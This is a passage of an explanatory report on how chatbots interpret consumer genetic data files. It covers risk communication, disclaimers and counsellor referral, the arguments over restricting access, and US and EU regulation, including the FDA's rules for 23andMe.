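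Human reviewers also miss mistakes. The same newsletter describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 clinicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients. Between 13 and 15 of them failed to correct errors in the drafts, and they sent 35% to 45% of the replies unedited.

Even a good review may leave mostly false findings. Suppose only one of a report's 20 findings is real. If a reviewer rejects 80% of the false findings and has an 80% chance of keeping the real one, about four false findings will remain. The share of findings that are real rises from 5% to about 17%.

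A reviewer probably does better with specific checks than with a general request to find mistakes. It could check how common each variant is, whether the laboratory marked the reading as doubtful, and whether large studies have confirmed the claim. Researchers could test this by inserting known errors into DNA files and counting how many the reviewer catches.

### Putting a risk into words

A natural frequency expresses a risk as a number of people in a group, such as "3 in 1,000 people". In a Cochrane review of 35 studies, Akl and colleagues (2011) found that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 75th percentile of understanding.

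Natural frequencies are especially useful for explaining false positives. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors medical test results to interpret, the doctors worked out the chance of disease correctly in 46% of cases when the information used natural frequencies and 10% when it used probabilities. A model could use this format for a doubtful chip result: "Of every six people with this result, about one really has the variant."

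Akl and colleagues also compared absolute and relative figures for the benefits of treatment. People thought relative reductions were larger and found them more persuasive, although they did not understand either format measurably better. Absolute figures may therefore be preferable mainly because they exaggerate the benefits less, not because people find them clearer.

Comparing a person's risk with the average helps them judge it, but can also influence their decisions. Fagerlin and colleagues (2007) asked 249 women to imagine having a certain risk of breast cancer and told them it was either above or below average. Women told their risk was above average were more willing to take a preventive drug, although both groups were given the same risk and the same benefit from the drug. A model should therefore give the absolute risk alongside the comparison.

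None of these studies involved genetic reports by language models. The closest evidence comes from *Design and user experience testing of a polygenic score report* (Brockman, Petronio and colleagues, 2021). Its authors first reviewed nine existing reports and found little agreement on format. Four gave an absolute risk, two a percentile, one an odds ratio, one a number of standard deviations, and one no number at all. A chatbot has to recognise which kind of figure a report uses before it can explain it.

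The researchers then interviewed ten people about an invented report on coronary artery disease. Many did not understand the odds ratio, and one thought 1.1 times the average meant about twice someone else's risk. Participants preferred percentiles and verbal labels, so the researchers removed the odds ratio. They also replaced the report's green and softened its red because participants had read the colours as safety and danger.

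People can be comfortable with percentiles and still misunderstand them. Most students in Driver and colleagues' study took a score at the 75th percentile to mean a 75% chance of disease. That mistake could easily go unnoticed in ten interviews. Some of Brockman and colleagues' participants also asked for an overall risk that included their lifestyle, which neither a percentile nor an odds ratio provides.

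A model could apply these findings to a sentence such as "You have five times the risk of a dangerous blood clot." For someone with one copy of factor V Leiden, a sounder version would be:

> Your file suggests that you have one copy of factor V Leiden. In a family study, about 3 in 1,000 people with this variant had a clot each year, compared with about 1 in 1,000 relatives without it. It's worth confirming the result with a clinical test, and mentioning it to a doctor before you start a contraceptive pill, become pregnant or have surgery.

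The new version corrects the size of the increase and adds the baseline, the period, the comparison group and a note on when the result might matter. "Suggests" is appropriate because the file could be wrong. Both frequencies use the same group size so readers can compare them directly.

### What disclaimers and referrals can do

A disclaimer can explain a limit that readers would not otherwise know about. In Brockman and colleagues' interviews, a grey box helped most participants understand that the score covered only genetic risk, but one still thought their lifestyle had affected it. Another said, "if I was low, I probably wouldn't have read the whole thing". People with low scores, who most need warnings about false reassurance, may therefore not read them.

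A disclaimer cannot correct a wrong answer, and a general one does not help readers find it. If "AI can make mistakes" appears below 60 findings, readers still don't know which to doubt. A warning such as "Chips usually misread variants this rare" is more useful because it identifies a specific weakness and suggests what to do about it. General labels may also have little effect on trust. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, telling readers that an answer came from an AI did not significantly reduce their trust in the less accurate answers.

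Advice to see a genetic counsellor can help more, if the person follows it, because a counsellor can ask about family history, find out why the person took the test and arrange a clinical test. Riconda (2026), writing for the public on behalf of the counsellors' society, suggests using AI to learn terms and prepare questions, but consulting a professional about personal results.

In a position statement adopted on April 29, 2026, the society said that AI should "complement, not replace" the human elements of genetic counselling. Counsellors who use AI must disclose it, verify the information and check any clinical interpretation. The society also called on developers to validate their tools in diverse populations and report their limitations openly. The statement covers professional practice and does not call for a ban on public use.

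The United States has several thousand genetic counsellors, who could not easily see everyone. If 6,000 of them divided up one-hour appointments with a tenth of 23andMe's 13 million customers, each would need about 217 hours, or more than five working weeks, on top of the time they spend with existing patients. It would therefore make sense to give priority to people with a strong family history or a result that could lead to surgery.

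### The case for restricting access

People who want to restrict unsupervised access make different proposals, but the general argument has four premises:

1. Results from DNA files are often wrong.
2. Lay readers cannot tell which results are wrong.
3. The errors lead to harm.
4. Professional supervision prevents that harm.

If all four are true, supporters of restriction conclude, people should receive these results only through a professional or an approved product.

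There is strong evidence that chip results for rare variants are often wrong, as most are false positives. The evidence that language models' results are often wrong is weaker and mostly indirect. Defenders of access argue that a model should be compared with the websites people used before, some of which labelled harmless variants "increased risk" and did not let users ask questions. A current agent can check ClinVar and explain its findings, so it may well be an improvement. But nobody appears to have tested agents and these sites on the same files, and an agent can also search for far more variants.

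There is also some evidence that lay readers cannot spot errors. Readers in Shekar and colleagues' study accepted most of the less accurate answers, and people in a large trial made poor decisions when using chatbots that performed well on their own. Defenders of unsupervised access can point out that customers understand many well-designed reports, which is a good reason to let people read accurate reports but doesn't show that they would notice an inaccurate one.

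The two sides disagree most about harm. The geneticist Robert Green told Vuksanaj (2025), in *The Double-Edged Code*, that there was "an expectation of catastrophic psychological distress" when his team began giving healthy people their genomic results. His studies, including randomised trials, found that people generally welcomed the information. The REVEAL study had similar results for Alzheimer's risk. Green thinks sequencing should become part of ordinary preventive care because 10% to 20% of healthy people have a risk of a single-gene disease.

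Others quoted in the article focus on different harms. The bioethicist Amy McGuire accepts that widespread distress has not appeared, but worries that results subtly change how people see themselves and how parents treat their children. The health policy researcher Kathryn Phillips points to the cost of follow-up tests, storage and reinterpretation. Sean Tunis, a former chief medical officer of Medicare, warns against "becoming overly enthusiastic about the value of information for its own sake". He argues that spending on false positives and unnecessary biopsies could take money from proven care.

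People can be calm about having an unnecessary scan, so low distress does not resolve the objection about cost. Green's findings also come from carefully organised studies, which makes them weaker evidence about inaccurate reports from chatbots. But the critics lack evidence of widespread harm, because most studies of consumer testing found small changes in behaviour and did not count unnecessary care.

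Supervision can prevent some errors. A doctor can order a confirmatory test, and people understand results better when a trained professional explains them. When US regulators authorised 23andMe's health risk reports in 2017, the bioethicist Hank Greely worried that customers might not understand the reports' limits without a counsellor, according to Stanford Law School's *23andMe Given Green Light To Sell DNA Tests For 10 Diseases* (2017).

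Professionals make mistakes too. The family members misdiagnosed with long QT syndrome were under medical care, and the specialists in the ClinGeX study were right in only 27% of assessments without AI. Those cases were difficult and the scoring was strict, so the figure does not apply to routine appointments. But it shows that supervision needs the right expertise, which a family doctor with little training in genetics may lack.

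Some defenders would reject the conclusion even if they accepted all four premises, because they think people have a right to information about their own bodies. *Policy Guidance for Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing Services* (Onstwedder, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) describes this argument from autonomy and the view that a test can have personal or educational value without improving health. Supporters of restriction can answer that a person's right to see their data does not give a company the right to sell unreliable interpretations of it. Relatives also have an interest, because one person's DNA reveals something about theirs.

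A restriction on companies would be easier to enforce than one on individuals, who can run an open model on their own computers. But strict limits on major products could push people towards less careful tools. Limits could also vary by variant. For example, a chatbot could explain a lactase variant freely, ask before revealing an APOE result and require a clinical test before discussing surgery for a BRCA variant.

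A more cautious approach is easier to justify for a public health system, which can decide what it pays for. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Predicting* (2024) recommends that Britain's National Health Service use AI-based genomic prediction only for well-defined needs. It also recommends setting minimum standards of accuracy and licensing only systems that meet them. These recommendations concern healthcare and do not settle what adults should be able to do with their own files.

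### What the FDA required of 23andMe

The FDA has faced a similar dispute before. In its *Warning Letter* (2013), the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its service, which offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions without authorisation. More than five years after sales began, the company still had not shown the FDA that the tests worked for their intended uses.

The letter warned that a false BRCA result could lead to preventive surgery, while a missed variant could leave a real risk unnoticed. It also warned that customers might change their doses or abandon treatment based on their drug-response results. It cited no customer who had come to harm. In its reply, 23andMe (2013) acknowledged that it had not met the agency's expectations on "timeline and communication".

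The FDA then authorised 23andMe's reports in stages, starting in 2015 with a carrier test for Bloom syndrome, a rare recessive disease. In April 2017 it authorised tests for ten health risks after reviewing data that included a user study, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS (2017). It authorised the report on three BRCA variants in March 2018. Later that year it authorised reports on how customers process drugs, after the company again submitted evidence that users understood them.

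The detailed rules for cancer reports appear in the FDA's *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System* (2025), which formally added the 2018 conditions to federal regulations. They address several of the errors that a chatbot can make:

- The test must agree with a reference method more than 99% of the time for each variant it reports.
- The company must explain which variants the test misses and what a negative result means.
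- It must tell customers to confirm results before taking medical action and explain how to reach a genetics professional.
- For a life-threatening disease with few treatment options, customers must be able to decline the result.
- At least 90% of people in a user study should understand each main concept, although the FDA can accept other criteria for some concepts.

The user study must include people of different ages and education levels who have never used the test. They first see an educational module, then answer questions about the sample reports within a limited time. The questions cover the test's purpose, results and limits, the appropriate response, and other factors that affect risk. 23andMe (2022) said in a presentation that scores in its studies consistently exceeded 90% for each concept.

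If a report just met the 90% standard on each of those five concepts, between 10% and 50% of readers would misunderstand at least one, depending on whether the same people made all the mistakes. The standard is still higher than the 79.1% average that Ostergren and colleagues found for earlier reports, although the tests were different.

According to the FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests*, the rules vary with the likely harm. Companies can sell carrier tests without advance review if they meet certain requirements. After the FDA clears a company's first health risk test, the company can usually add others without a new review. The agency requires review of cancer and drug-response tests but generally does not review ancestry or low-risk wellness tests.

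Customers can use a chatbot to get around some of these limits. The drug reports that the FDA authorised in 2018 could describe how a customer processes drugs, but not whether a particular drug would work. A customer can download the raw data and ask a chatbot whether the drug would work, and the answer does not have to pass a comprehension study first.

### How the rules treat a general chatbot

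In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Park and Cohen (2024) explain in *The Regulation of Polygenic Risk Scores* that this definition is broad and depends on the intended use. A company that advertised a chatbot for predicting disease from DNA files would probably be selling a device. A general assistant that accepts such files is harder to classify.

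Congress has excluded some medical decision software from FDA device regulation, but the exclusion covers recommendations to health professionals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. It would not cover advice to a customer. According to the National Law Review, the software must also not analyse a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, though lawyers could argue about whether a downloaded text file counts as such a signal.

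The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that a company can't escape regulation just by stating that its product is not for diagnosis. The argument concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI promotes for understanding test results while saying that it does not diagnose. This argument is not a legal ruling, and the FDA has not announced a specific policy on chatbots that read DNA files.

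On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to them. The FDA's paper asks for views and does not create binding rules. The FDA (2026) accepted comments until October 19 and received hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

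One proposal would rate a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this idea in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. An explanation of a lactase result would rate low on seriousness, while advice to stop a heart drug because of a genotype would rate high.

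Under another proposal, which resembles the way doctors qualify to practise, companies would test a product on benchmarks and then confirm how it performs in clinical use. RAPS reports that this would assess the product people use rather than the underlying model. That would suit DNA chatbots, because the same model may answer from memory in one product and check ClinVar in another. The FDA could also require a comprehension study based on a sample of real conversations, since no company can test every possible answer in advance.

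The European Union also relies heavily on the maker's stated purpose. Its regulation on laboratory diagnostics covers software intended to reveal a predisposition to disease. The regulation places human genetic tests in the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent body must assess them before sale. These rules would probably cover an app sold for finding disease risks in DNA files, but probably not a general chatbot unless its maker promoted it for that purpose.

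The EU's AI Act also generally requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and it sets stricter requirements for medical AI that needs an independent assessment. A general chatbot does not become a medical device just because someone uploads a DNA file. The counsellors' newsletter also describes an analysis by Ankolekar, who found a wide gap between meeting the Act's transparency requirements and making sure that patients understand. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty understanding health information.

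Onstwedder and colleagues conclude that consumer genetic testing falls into a regulatory gap on both sides of the Atlantic because most of the relevant laws apply to tests within ordinary healthcare. Some European countries have stricter rules, such as France, which bans people from buying these tests for themselves, and Germany, which requires a doctor's involvement in medical genetic testing. But customers can order from companies abroad, and laws about who may perform a test do little to control how a chatbot interprets a genetic data file that someone already has.
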